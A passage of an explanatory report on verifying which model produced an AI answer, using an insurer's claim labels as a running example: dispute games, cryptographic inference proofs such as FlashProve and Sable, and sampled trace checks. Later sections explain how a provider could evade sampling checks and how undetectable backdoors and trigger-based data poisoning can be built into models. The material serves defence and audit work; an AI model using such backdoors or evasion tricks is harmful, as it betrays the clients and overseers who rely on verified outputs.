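
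### Searching for the first disputed step

Two parties that start from the same data and end with different results must diverge at some step. The referee only has to find that step and check it.

Each party must be able to reproduce its state, meaning everything in the computer's memory, after any step. To commit to a state without sending gigabytes of data, a party builds a Merkle tree over it and sends the referee only the root. The referee compares the two parties' roots halfway through the computation. If the roots match, the parties diverged later; otherwise, they diverged earlier. The referee then repeats the comparison on the half where they diverged.

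Suppose the computation has 1,048,576 steps, or 2²⁰, and the provider goes wrong at step 700,001:

| Round | Disputed range | Referee compares the states after step | Roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1,048,576 | 524,288 | Same |
| 2 | 524,288 to 1,048,576 | 786,432 | Different |
| 3 | 524,288 to 786,432 | 655,360 | Same |
| 4 | 655,360 to 786,432 | 720,896 | Different |
| … | … | … | … |
| 20 | 700,000 to 700,002 | 700,001 | Different |

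After 20 rounds, the parties agree on the state after step 700,000 but not on the state after step 700,001. Suppose that step adds 0.5 to 2.25. The auditor sends the referee these two numbers, with the hashes that link them to the agreed root. The referee adds them, puts 2.75 in its place in the tree and recomputes the root. The new root matches the auditor's, so the provider loses.

A party can't escape by inventing roots during the search. Whatever it sends, the parties still agree at the start of the disputed range and disagree at the end, so the search always finishes at a step that at most one of them did correctly. Refusing to answer doesn't help either. In Teutsch and Reitwießner's *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2017), a party that misses a deadline loses.

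The number of rounds grows slowly with the size of the computation. A model with 8 billion parameters does roughly 16 billion additions and multiplications per token, and searching through them would take 34 rounds. The parties can shorten the search by sending more roots per round. With *c* roots per round, searching a computation of *t* steps takes log *t* / log *c* rounds, so 32 roots per round would reduce the 20 rounds above to four.

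### What the method assumes

At least one party must be honest. If the provider and the auditor collude on the same wrong label, no dispute begins. If both are dishonest but give different labels, the referee exposes one and accepts the other's wrong answer. Two honest companies can also fail together, for example because they rent machines in the same data centre.

Each party also needs the weights to run the model. Their arithmetic must be reproducible, because otherwise rounding would make two honest parties' results differ somewhere, and the referee would rule against one of them.

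*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) relaxes this last requirement. It sets a tolerance for each operator (a large unit of work such as a matrix multiplication) based on how much results differed between four types of GPU. The search then looks for the first operator whose results differ by more than its tolerance. In tests on four models, the search took 11 to 13 rounds, and the challenger had to do between 0.39 and 1.24 times the computation of one pass through the model.

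Once the dispute narrows to a single operator, the referee can reject any result outside the worst-case rounding error. This limit is too loose by itself, because attackers who added small errors throughout Qwen3-8B changed its next token in up to 2.4% of attempts. The measured tolerances, which are 100 to 1,000 times tighter, blocked every attempt. When a result is within the worst-case limit but outside the measured tolerances, a committee has to re-run the operator and vote. TAO therefore needs an honest majority on that committee, whereas exact arithmetic needs only one honest party.

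### Verde

A GPU does thousands of additions at once, so it has no single sequence of steps to search, and hashing the whole memory after each addition would be far too slow. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats each operator as one step. It first finds the inference or training step where the parties diverged, then the operator within it. It skips the binary search because each stage has few enough hashes to send all at once.

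Each party describes the disputed operator in a record that lists the operation, where its inputs came from, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The referee can often decide without computing anything. If the records name different operations, it looks up the right one in the model's specification. If they list different weights, it asks for the Merkle hashes that link the weights to the agreed starting state, which only the honest party can supply. It recomputes the operator only if the parties agree on everything except the output. Recomputing it takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model.

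Verde's exact comparisons depend on RepOps, a library that fixes the order of additions on every GPU. For Llama models, it added this much to the time for inference:

| Model | GPU | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama with 1 billion parameters | A100, 40 GB | 58% |
| Llama with 1 billion parameters | T4, 16 GB | 218% |
| Llama with 8 billion parameters | A100, 80 GB | 98% |

The client also pays for two runs, so checking the larger model costs about four times as much as running it once in the usual way. For most providers the cost is higher still, because they usually serve models in 16 bits or fewer, while RepOps supports only 32-bit arithmetic and is compared here with ordinary 32-bit runs. RepOps also works on only one GPU at a time, which rules out the largest models.

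Eight of the nine authors work at Gensyn, a company building a network for outsourced machine learning. They leave the question of how to pay the participants to future work.

### EigenAI

EigenAI's byte-for-byte comparison makes the search unnecessary, because verifiers simply repeat the whole request. Alves and colleagues describe the process as follows:

1. The provider signs a receipt and publishes it with an encrypted copy of the request and answer.
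2. During a fixed challenge period, anyone can ask a few verifiers for a light audit, which carries no penalty, or file a full challenge.
3. In a full challenge, the system selects a committee of verifiers, giving more weight to those with larger deposits. They decrypt the request inside trusted execution environments and run it again.
4. If at least two-thirds find that the bytes match, the answer stands. Otherwise, the provider loses its deposit and the committee's majority answer replaces the original.

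The insurer would have to treat each label as provisional until the challenge period ended. Waiting is easy for a repair bill that the insurer pays within a month, but it would make the label useless for roadside assistance.

In tests, all 10,000 runs on H100 GPUs matched, but no runs matched between an A100 and an H100. Making inference repeatable slowed it by 1.8%. This is much less than the slowdown from the batch-invariant modes in SGLang and vLLM, but Alves and colleagues measured the 1.8% against a different program, llama.cpp, with batches of eight requests.

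They also write that a single honest verifier is enough to detect fraud, but proving it requires a committee vote. The design assumes that verifiers holding two-thirds of the deposits are honest. Under the voting rule, an honest provider loses if just over a third of the committee votes against it. The privacy of the insurer's claims depends on the trusted hardware, which researchers with physical access have broken. All the authors work at Eigen Labs, which sells the platform.

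### VeriLLM

In *VeriLLM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) try to reduce the computation needed for the second run. Their verifiers process the finished reply in a single pass, as the auditor does in Token-DiFR, and compare the model's internal values within a tolerance. The model can be spread over several machines, with separate verifiers for each part.

The paper puts the overhead of verification at about 1% of inference, but its own numbers don't support this. For a test with a 512-token prompt and a 128-token reply, the text gives 0.78%, while the table of timings shows 2.4% of the total time for the verifiers' pass and another 1.1% for recording the result on a blockchain. The paper's formula for the 1% figure divides the prompt's length by the combined length of prompt and reply, which would give 80% for this test. The timings also count verifiers running in parallel as one, so the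 total computation is greater than they suggest.

The insurer would save almost nothing, because generating a one-word label takes only one pass through the claim and checking it takes about as much work.

With the chosen tolerances, VeriLLM detected 99.85% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1.9% of honest runs. If verifiers checked all 100,000 of the insurer's yearly claims, an honest provider would face about 1,900 false accusations a year, so the provider needs a way to appeal.

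Wang and colleagues give an example of how to price one. A provider earns 6 units if the verifiers accept its answer and loses 2 if they reject it. It can appeal to a larger committee, which leaves it with 6 if it wins and −10 if it loses. With a chance *p* of winning, an appeal is worthwhile when

6*p* − 10(1 − *p*) > −2,

which means *p* > 0.5. If most verifiers in the network are honest, honest providers will appeal and cheats won't.

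The larger committee is less likely to have a dishonest majority by chance. If 30% of verifiers are dishonest, they outnumber the honest ones on 22% of three-member committees but on under 3% of 21-member committees. A dishonest majority can also accept a false answer, which is the mistake that hurts the insurer. A verifier may then ask for a second round, but the example sets no reward for doing so. Six of the ten authors are at Gradient, which develops a network of this kind.

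### When does cheating pay?

All these systems rely on penalties. A provider that cares only about money will cheat if the saving exceeds the chance of being caught times the penalty. Yao and colleagues add a correction for false accusations. If an honest run costs *C* and a cheap substitute costs *C*′, the penalty *S* must satisfy

*S* > (*C* − *C*′) / (*d* − *f*),

where *d* is the chance that a false answer leads to a penalty, and *f* is the chance that an honest one does.

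Suppose the contracted model costs the provider 1 cent per claim and a smaller one costs 0.2 cents. If *d* is 1% and *f* is 0.2%, the penalty must exceed 0.8 / 0.008 = 100 cents, or $1 for each false label. If honest answers led to penalties as often as false ones, no penalty would work, because honesty would not reduce the provider's penalties.

A one-dollar penalty deters only a provider that cheats to save on computing. If an employee of the provider can get a friend's $20,000 claim paid by changing one label, a 1% chance of being caught calls for a penalty of about $2 million. Yao and colleagues treat such targeted cheating as unprofitable because it costs more than the provider's fee, but they don't count money from outside the system. An insurer should base the penalty on the value of the decision and check large claims more often.

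### Paying verifiers to keep looking

Penalties have no effect unless somebody checks. Teutsch and Reitwießner explain why it is hard to pay auditors in a way that keeps them checking. If the insurer pays the auditor for each check, the auditor can approve everything without running the model. If the insurer pays only when the auditor finds a fault, and the threat of penalties keeps the provider honest, the auditor earns nothing and stops checking, so the provider can then cheat without being caught.

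TrueBit, a system designed for the Ethereum blockchain, uses deliberate errors to give verifiers a reason to keep checking. About once in every thousand tasks, at random, the system makes the provider submit a wrong answer, and a verifier who reports it wins a jackpot. If a check costs 1 cent, the jackpot must be at least $10 to cover a thousand checks. Deposits must be larger than the expected jackpot, or a provider could give a wrong answer and collect the jackpot by challenging itself.

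Planting errors is expensive in an open network of anonymous participants, where Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that clients would pay an extra 500 to 5,000% of the cost of each task. An insurer that hires a known auditor can do it much more cheaply, by slipping altered labels into the records it sends for checking. The provider would have to sign the altered records too, because otherwise the auditor could spot them by their invalid signatures without running the model.

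If verifiers announced their results one after another, a lazy verifier could also copy an earlier answer and collect the same fee. VeriLLM prevents this by making every verifier commit before anyone reveals a result. Each verifier publishes a Merkle root of the internal values it computed. A random draw then determines which of those values it must reveal, so a verifier that did no work will almost certainly fail.

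Committing to the label alone would be much weaker than also committing to the model's internal values. Most claims are routine, so a verifier could commit to "pay" every time without running the model and usually be right, but it couldn't guess thousands of internal values. Two verifiers with the same owner could still run the model once and submit the result twice, so the insurer should choose verifiers that have no connection to each other or to the provider.

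### Why closed models don't fit

These systems suit open-weight models because anyone can run the model and challenge a provider's answer. With a closed model, the referee needs only the weights for the disputed operator, which the provider could reveal with hashes linking them to its model commitment. But the challenger needs the entire model, both to notice that an answer is wrong and to produce its own states during the search.

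Yao and colleagues suggest that a closed provider could open its commitments to approved parties. The provider would then have to trust an outside auditor with its weights, which are its most valuable asset. Anthropic's models also run on Amazon's and Google's clouds, so one host could in principle challenge another. That might expose a faulty or dishonest host, but not a change that Anthropic made on every host. An insurer that uses a closed model and has no auditor with access to the weights would need the provider to prove that it ran the computation correctly without revealing them.

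## Can a cryptographic proof replace trust in the provider?

A provider can prove that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights. It publishes a commitment to the weights once, then sends a proof with each reply. The client's software checks the proof against the commitment, the request and the reply. A provider that ran a different model has practically no chance of making a proof that passes, even if it owns the machines and nobody else holds the weights. Attestation is weaker here because an owner can tamper with its own hardware.

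Making one of these proofs takes roughly 40 to 95 times as much computing as running the model. The proof covers an integer surrogate, which is a version of the model rewritten in whole-number arithmetic. The surrogate's answers often differ from those of the model the provider normally serves.

### Checking a matrix product without computing it

Most of the time it takes to run a language model goes to multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. In the 1970s the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a matrix product with far less work than it takes to compute one.

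Let *A* have the rows (2, 1) and (3, 4), and *B* the rows (5, 2) and (1, 6). Each entry of the product combines a row of *A* with a column of *B*, so the top-left entry is 2 × 5 + 1 × 1 = 11. The full product has the rows (11, 10) and (19, 30). Now suppose the provider returns a matrix *C* with the rows (11, 10) and (19, 31), so the last entry is wrong. The verifier picks two random numbers, *r* = (3, 7), and does three short calculations:

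1. *B* times *r* gives (5 × 3 + 2 × 7, 1 × 3 + 6 × 7) = (29, 45).
2. *A* times that result gives (2 × 29 + 1 × 45, 3 × 29 + 4 × 45) = (103, 267).
3. *C* times *r* gives (11 × 3 + 10 × 7, 19 × 3 + 31 × 7) = (103, 274).

If *C* were the true product, the second and third results would be equal. They differ in the last number, so the verifier rejects *C*.

The verifier only multiplied a matrix by a short list of numbers, never by another matrix. This saves no work with matrices this small, but some models with 32 billion parameters use matrices 5,120 numbers wide. Multiplying two square matrices of that size takes about 134 billion multiplications, while the check takes about 79 million, or 1,700 times fewer.

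A wrong matrix can pass the check by chance. If the two entries in a row are off by *d*₁ and *d*₂, the errors cancel only when *d*₁*r*₁ + *d*₂*r*₂ = 0. If the second entry is wrong, at most one value of *r*₂ satisfies this equation for any given *r*₁. If the verifier draws from two billion possible values, a wrong matrix has at most a one in two billion chance of passing.

The provider must commit to *C* before it learns *r*. If it knew that *r* was (3, 7), it could return a bottom row of (26, 27). Since 26 × 3 + 27 × 7 = 267, the check would pass even though both entries are wrong.

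### From one product to a whole model

Freivalds' check is not enough for a closed model, because the verifier has to read both matrices, and one of them contains the weights. A model also performs operations other than matrix multiplication. Proof systems therefore begin by writing the whole forward pass, the computation from the input tokens to the scores for the next token, as equations over whole numbers.

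For example, if the model has to divide 1,000 by 64 and round to the nearest whole number, the answer is 16. The proof system writes this as 1,000 + 32 = 64 × 16 + 8 and requires the remainder, here 8, to lie between 0 and 63. Only 16 satisfies both conditions. For functions such as exponentials, the system publishes a table of inputs and outputs, and the provider proves that every pair it used appears in the table.

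Proof systems keep numbers manageable by calculating modulo a large prime, much as a clock calculates modulo 12. On a clock, 3 and 15 are the same, and a provider could exploit such matches to change a computation while all the equations still balanced. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system from MoonMath.ai, prevents this by proving that every quantity stays within a limit. For example, the largest sums in a linear layer stay below 2²⁹, while the prime is about 2³¹.

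The resulting list of equations is too long for a verifier to check one by one. For one text of 16,384 tokens and a 32-billion-parameter model, Solberg counts about 600 billion recorded values and 700 billion table lookups. The verifier therefore combines the equations into a few large sums and checks those with the **sumcheck protocol**.

A tiny case shows the idea. The provider claims that the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 8 add up to 18. The two parties label the numbers with pairs of bits, (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and use a formula that gives the right number for each label:

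*f*(*x*, *y*) = 3 − *x* + 2*y* + 4*xy*.

The formula also has values at points that are not labels, such as (4, 6), and the check relies on them:

1. The provider adds up the two cases *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 and sends the result, 8 + 2*x*. The verifier tries *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 and gets 8 + 10 = 18, as claimed.
2. The verifier picks a random value, *x* = 4, for which the provider's formula gives 16. The provider must now show that *f*(4, 0) + *f*(4, 1) = 16.
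3. The provider sends *f*(4, *y*) = −1 + 18*y*. The verifier tries *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 and gets −1 + 17 = 16.
4. The verifier picks *y* = 6, for which the provider's formula gives 107. It then checks a single value of the original formula: *f*(4, 6) = 3 − 4 + 12 + 96 = 107.

A provider that claimed a total of 19 would have to send a false formula in the first step, such as 8 + 3*x*. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and this one crosses the true line at *x* = 0. At *x* = 4 it gives 20 instead of 16, so the provider has to lie again in the next step to support the first lie. The last step exposes the lie unless one of the random numbers is a point where the false and true formulas agree.

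Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a million terms takes 20 rounds. Every entry of a matrix product is such a sum, with each term multiplying a value from the layer's input by a weight. Because the terms are products, the provider sends curves instead of straight lines. Two such curves can cross twice, but with billions of possible random values, the chance of picking a crossing is still tiny.

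The verifier works backwards from the model's output. Sumcheck turns a claim about a layer's output into a claim about one value of the formula for its input and one value of the formula for its weights. Each layer's input is the previous layer's output, so the process repeats until it reaches the prompt, which the verifier knows. This leaves a set of claims about the weights.

The verifier cannot check those claims against an ordinary hash of the weights file without having the whole file. The provider therefore encodes the weights as a longer list, so that changing one weight changes more than half of the entries, and publishes the root of a Merkle tree over the list. The verifier can then test the claims by checking a few random entries, which in Sable means 153 positions in each column of encoded weights.

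So far the verifier has had to send random numbers to the provider. In practice, the provider replaces them with hashes of everything it has written up to that point, so it cannot know a number before it has fixed the statements that the number will test. This produces a single file that anyone, including a court, can check years later.

### What current systems can prove

In 2024, zkLLM proved one inference by a model of up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. Since then, *DeepProve*, an open-source system built on sumcheck, has proved inference for GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 2 from the first step through the choice of the next token. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately and links the proofs with commitments. Its proofs for a 12-layer model total only about 83 kilobytes.

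Proofs for larger models took far longer. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve, which Anthropic released on November 2, 2026, can prove the same amount in about nine seconds when it works on a full batch. Anthropic's staff and fellows worked on it with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, according to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026).

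The table compares FlashProve with Sable, which Solberg developed at about the same time.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, with about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters active per token | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Hardware | One H100 | One RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Speed | About 110 tokens per second, in batches of 24 requests | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, or 44 per second |
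| What a proof covers | By default, one token chosen at temperature zero | The whole reply, including random sampling and where it stops |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to verify | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one | 19 seconds on one processor core |
| Extra computing | 72 to 94 times the GPU time of vLLM | 41 to 50 times the time of Sable's own integer engine |
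| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The two overhead multiples are not directly comparable. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* explains that FlashProve's figures compare it with ordinary serving software on eight H100s, and the higher one comes from the heaviest load tested. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, adds that the software was only processing prompts, which takes less time per token than generating a reply. The multiple would be lower for a service that mostly writes long answers, but it is about right for an insurer that sends a page of text and gets back one word.

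FlashProve is fast largely because it works only with mixture-of-experts models, which use a small part of their weights for each token, and because it proves many requests together after the model has answered them. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports only 17 tokens per second for a single request. A single claim of 1,024 tokens would therefore take about a minute to prove, while 24 such claims proved together take under four minutes. In batches of 24, one H100 could prove all 100,000 of the insurer's yearly claims in about 11 days.

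FlashProve's default mode suits this insurer because it proves the most likely next token after a given text, and the insurer's label is a single token. A client that wants longer replies must use a different mode, which checks every token but accepts some that were not the model's first choice. FlashProve does not check random sampling. Solberg points out that if somebody cuts a reply short, FlashProve accepts it as complete. Sable rejects the shortened reply because its proof includes the rule for when the model stops.

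A closed provider needs a system that keeps its weights hidden. Every Sable proof reveals a few entries of the encoded weights, and Solberg calculates that a client could reconstruct them all after about 19,000 proofs. The insurer's claims would generate that many in about ten weeks. Solberg therefore recommends Sable only for open-weight models, as a tool for auditors who can handle large proofs. Solberg plans to add a layer that hides the weights and shrinks the proof.

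FlashProve is a zkSNARK, a short proof that the provider can make without questions from the verifier and that reveals nothing about the weights. It hides the weights by mixing in random numbers. One commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches, or about 16 million requests, after which the provider has to repeat the 39-minute setup. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) notes that FlashProve does not hide the model's architecture and that the time taken to make a proof might leak information about the weights.

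The start-up Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second on a different model but has not published its code. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company describes its results as alpha measurements on one H100 and limits texts to 16,000 tokens.

As far as these releases show, no provider sends such proofs to its customers yet. Anthropic has not announced any plans to use FlashProve with Claude, and FlashProve's code repository describes it as an unmaintained research artefact.

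### What the client still has to trust

The client has to get the model commitment from someone other than the provider, because a provider that supplies its own could commit to a cheaper model than the one it advertises and then produce a valid proof that it ran the cheaper model. Anyone can recompute the commitment for an open-weight model from the public files, but for a closed model, someone who has seen the weights must vouch for it.

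If the provider chose the weights in private, a proof about them also does not show how much computation the provider did, as Gong and colleagues argued in 2026.

The client must know the full text that the model read, including any system prompt that the provider added. In Sable, the client splits this text into tokens itself. If the provider secretly inserts "approve when in doubt", its proof will be about a different text from the client's, and the client's check will fail. This protects the insurer, but many providers regard their system prompts as trade secrets and would not want to reveal them.

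A proof also does not identify who sent the reply. Anyone who holds the weights can make one, and for an open-weight model that means anyone with enough computing power. An insurer that may need to show a court who issued a label should ask the provider to sign the reply and the proof together.

The proof hides the weights from the client, but *NanoZK* states that the provider can still read the client's prompt, as it can with any ordinary hosted model.

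Finally, the client relies on the software that checks the proof. A mistake in one equation could let a false proof through, and such mistakes are hard to find by reading the code. Anthropic used its model Claude to help optimise FlashProve, which made an independent check more important. The team wrote the protocol in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematical proofs, and proved that it hides the weights and has only a negligible chance of accepting a false statement.

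FlashProve has two programs for verifying its proofs. The theorems cover only the slow one, which is written in Lean. Clients would normally use the fast one, which is written in C++. The two programs agreed on every test proof. But Help Net Security reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the working code all describe the same system, so a person still has to compare them.

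The program that makes the proofs has no formal guarantee either. A fault in it matters more to the provider than to the client, because a program that masks its numbers badly could reveal the weights. The client is still protected by a sound verifier, which rejects a false proof however the provider produced it.

### The proof covers an integer version of the model

Equations over whole numbers cannot describe ordinary floating-point inference, whose results vary with the server's load. FlashProve and Sable therefore both prove an integer version of the computation instead.

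The surrogate often disagrees with the original. Solberg cites FlashProve's own tests on Wikipedia text, in which the surrogate's most likely token differed from the 16-bit original's at 6.8% of positions in one set and 9.4% in another. That is more than 20 times the rate that Cooper and colleagues' formula gives for moving a model from one type of GPU to another.

If each token has a 6.8% chance of differing, a 100-token reply will match in full only about once in 1,100 cases. Anthropic's researchers compared 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference with the integer model's choices, and none matched at every token. According to Ticong, this shows that the two ways of running the model are incompatible and gives no reason to suspect that anyone substituted a model.

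An honest provider that serves the floating-point model therefore could not prove most of its longer replies under the strict rule. As an alternative, FlashProve accepts tokens that score slightly below the integer model's first choice. The provider or client sets how far below they may score and how often this is allowed. This tolerance lets the provider choose between labels with nearly equal scores. Ticong also warns that a reply that passes this looser check might have come from another source, since the check shows only that the text is plausible under the committed model.

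Solberg's solution is to serve the integer model itself, so that the client receives exactly the text that the proof covers. The integer model must then be good enough to replace the 16-bit model. For Qwen2.5-32B, the integer model's first choice of token matches the 16-bit model's at 86.3% of positions. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, is 8.3% higher.

These numbers may understate how well the surrogate works in use, because two models can choose different words and still reach the same answer. Solberg's integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. An insurer that wanted proofs could test the integer version on past claims and, if the labels were accurate enough, name that version in its contract.

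Serving the integer model also makes it possible to prove random sampling. Sable calculates the sampling seed from the prompt, the model commitment and a nonce supplied by the client, so the provider cannot pick a favourable seed. The provider could still refuse to answer, claim a technical fault and wait for the client to try again with a new nonce. Solberg suggests that clients count refusals for each prompt, or reveal the nonce only after the provider has promised to answer.

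Some refusals to supply a proof are genuine, because certain inputs push a number inside Sable's integer model beyond its permitted range and no proof exists. A client can confirm this by repeating the calculation, but only if the model's weights are public. Song sees a further problem for the provider. Whether a proof succeeds depends on hidden values inside the model, so each failure reveals a little about them. After enough carefully chosen requests, a client could use the pattern of failures to learn something the proof was supposed to hide.

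### Checking a sample of the computation

The provider can avoid the surrogate and much of the computation by proving only a random sample of what it did. It runs the model normally and keeps a trace, a record of the values that pass between steps. It sends the root of a Merkle tree over the trace with its reply. Once the root is fixed, a random draw selects some steps. For each of these, the provider reveals the inputs and output, with the hashes that link them to the root, and the verifier repeats the step. Anchuri and colleagues proposed checking inference with Merkle-committed traces in 2026.

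The verifier only needs to allow for rounding within a single step, because it starts from the values the provider recorded. Small differences do not build up from layer to layer, as they do when an auditor re-runs the whole model.

How much the sample catches depends on how much the provider changed. If a share *σ* of the steps is wrong and the verifier checks *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one wrong step is

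1 − (1 − *σ*)^*k*.

If a provider uses a cheaper model for the whole reply, nearly every step will be wrong, and a few random checks will reveal the substitution. If only one step in 1,000 is wrong, 100 checks find it less than 10% of the time. Sampling therefore works well against a provider that wants to save money, but poorly against an employee who alters a single value to get a friend's claim paid.

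A simple version of this method reveals parts of the weights and of the model's internal values to the verifier. Song's FlashProve-Next is designed to avoid this disclosure. The provider commits to the weights in the number format it uses to run the model, along with the hidden system prompt, the sampling rule and the rounding error allowed for each type of operation. The server then runs as usual while recording its trace. Afterwards, a separate program proves in zero knowledge that each sampled step lies within its rounding limit.

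Song needs more samples than the formula might suggest, because the provider can manipulate the random draw. In the version that anybody can check, the positions come from a hash of the provider's own commitment. A dishonest provider could alter an unimportant value, hash again, and repeat until the sample missed the bad steps. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts. With half of the steps wrong and 105 samples, one attempt succeeds with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so the chance that any of them succeeds is about 2⁻⁴¹. The design draws three separate groups of 105 samples, 315 in total. If the random numbers come from an outside source after the provider has committed, Song uses 153 samples and accepts a higher risk of error.

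The number 105 follows from a threshold that the provider publishes. FlashProve-Next guarantees to catch a provider only if the share of bad computation, or the share of tokens that break the sampling rule, reaches that threshold. The default is one half. A lower threshold needs more samples and makes each proof more expensive:

| Share of bad computation or tokens that the system guarantees to catch | Samples | Cost of proving, compared with the default |
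|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 315 | 1 |
| 30% or more | 615 | 1.95 times |
| 20% or more | 981 | 3.1 times |
| 10% or more | 2,073 | 6.6 times |

Song states that the default lets a provider skip just under half of the computation, or substitute just under half of the tokens, in every reply. Song chose this threshold with common forms of cheating in mind, and most of them exceed it. Switching to a cheaper model makes almost every step wrong. In a test where Song quantized all the matrix multiplications, steps that accounted for 68% of the computation fell outside their rounding limits.

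For the insurer, the more serious gap is that the guarantee may not cover a false label in a longer reply. If the reply contains only the label, a false label is 100% of the tokens and the guarantee covers it. But if the model adds a 20-token explanation, the false label is only about 5% of the tokens, below the lowest threshold in the table. The insurer could close this gap by requesting the label and the explanation separately.

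The system can miss some shortcuts because they don't exceed any threshold. When a model reads a long text, it gives most of the earlier tokens very little attention, and ignoring them changes the result by less than the permitted rounding error. Song measured how much computation a provider could save this way if it knew in advance which tokens to ignore. When the system checked only the outputs, the provider could save 12 to 15% for texts of about 4,000 tokens and 34 to 55% for texts of 16,000 to 32,000. Recording one more value from the attention step reduced the savings to 6 to 8% and 19 to 37%.

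A more elaborate trick sets the model's internal values for the early part of a text to zero after the first few layers. Every later step is then consistent with its recorded inputs, although the model has lost most of the information in the text. Song estimates that this could avoid about 70% of the work of processing the prompt in an 80-layer model, and that hardly any of the remaining steps would count as wrong. Nobody has measured how badly it would damage the answers. Song considers the trick too exotic to defend against because its only purpose would be to deceive this one system. That is reasonable while nobody uses the system, but a provider would have an incentive to develop such tricks once clients relied on it.

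FlashProve-Next is also much less mature than the systems that prove everything. The largest model for which Song reports a proof time with hidden weights has only 600 million parameters, and that proof used 153 samples and took 450 seconds on a GPU. The mathematical argument that the newest version hides the weights is still incomplete. On a model with 30 billion parameters, Song demonstrated one component of the proof, which took 1.5 seconds and did not hide the weights it used. In calibration tests on five models, no honest step exceeded its rounding limit in 1.85 million blocks of matrix arithmetic and 1.96 million rows of other operations, which suggests that honest providers would rarely fail.

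## Does a verified output mean a correct or safe one?

Every method described so far shows that a stated computation took place, so a wrong output from a flawed model can still be verified. Suppose the insurer's model has learned to treat handwritten repair estimates as a sign of fraud, and it labels an honest claimant's case "investigate". The developer signed the weights, the receipt identifies them, the attested server loaded them, and both the auditor's re-run and a cryptographic proof confirm the label. The label is still wrong, and the evidence shows only that the model produced it.

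### Backdoors in the committed weights

A model commitment fixes the weights, including any flaws in them. One flaw that is especially hard to find is a backdoor, a behaviour that a trainer hides in a model and can trigger with a secret. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to work out how to change a few bits of any application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves it. The company could sell this service to applicants. The classifier treats ordinary applications normally, so it passes the bank's accuracy tests.

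Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no feasible amount of testing can find some backdoors of this kind. In their most general construction, which works on any classifier, the trainer adds a component that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a digital signature on it. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the classifier's answer. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The proof relies only on the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of cryptography relies on the same assumption. Someone who inspects the weights might still notice the added component, because this construction isn't designed to hide it.

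A second construction withstands even an inspector who has the weights and the training data, but the proof covers only two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer. One of them, called random Fourier features, decides by the sign of

Σᵢ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)),

where *x* is the input, *g*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are random, and training sets the weights *w*ᵢ. A dishonest trainer draws the *g*ᵢ from a special distribution, so that adding a secret vector to any input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. This flips the sign of every term, and the decision flips too. Distinguishing these vectors from ordinary random ones is as hard as certain lattice problems, which also underlie post-quantum cryptography. For the other kind of network, the proof relies on the difficulty of detecting a faint pattern in a few coordinates of random data, a problem known as sparse PCA.

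In both cases, the trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A proof that training followed the algorithm would therefore not rule out a backdoor unless it also showed where the random numbers came from. A client could supply them, but this helps only if the client designed the training and is just renting computing power. It would not help the insurer, which uses a model that somebody else designed.

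Later work has extended these results. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar guarantee for pre-trained image classifiers, again assuming that sparse PCA is hard. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes a backdoor that an inspector could not reliably detect even with unlimited computing power. This result applies to deep networks that begin with a fixed random layer and meet two other conditions.

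Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that the 2022 paper never showed that the key gives its holder an advantage. In the construction with cosines, the backdoor is well hidden, but someone without the key can efficiently find even stronger manipulations.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that a common kind of backdoor cannot hide this well. Many attacks on language models poison the training data by adding examples that teach the model to respond to a trigger. If the model learns the rule for recognising the trigger only through the labels on those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples could repeat the training and learn the rule too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and stayed hidden from such a defender. But the defender needs examples of triggered inputs,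 which may be hard to get. The argument also doesn't apply to the 2022 constructions, because they don't depend on poisoned labels.

The insurer's model is a large language model, and nobody has shown a practical way to hide a backdoor in one from every feasible inspection of its weights. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, the existing construction for language models relies on a cryptographic tool that is far too inefficient to use. The result for ordinary testing is more relevant, because the insurer could try a million claims, find nothing wrong, and still be unable to rule out a backdoor that responds only to a valid signature.

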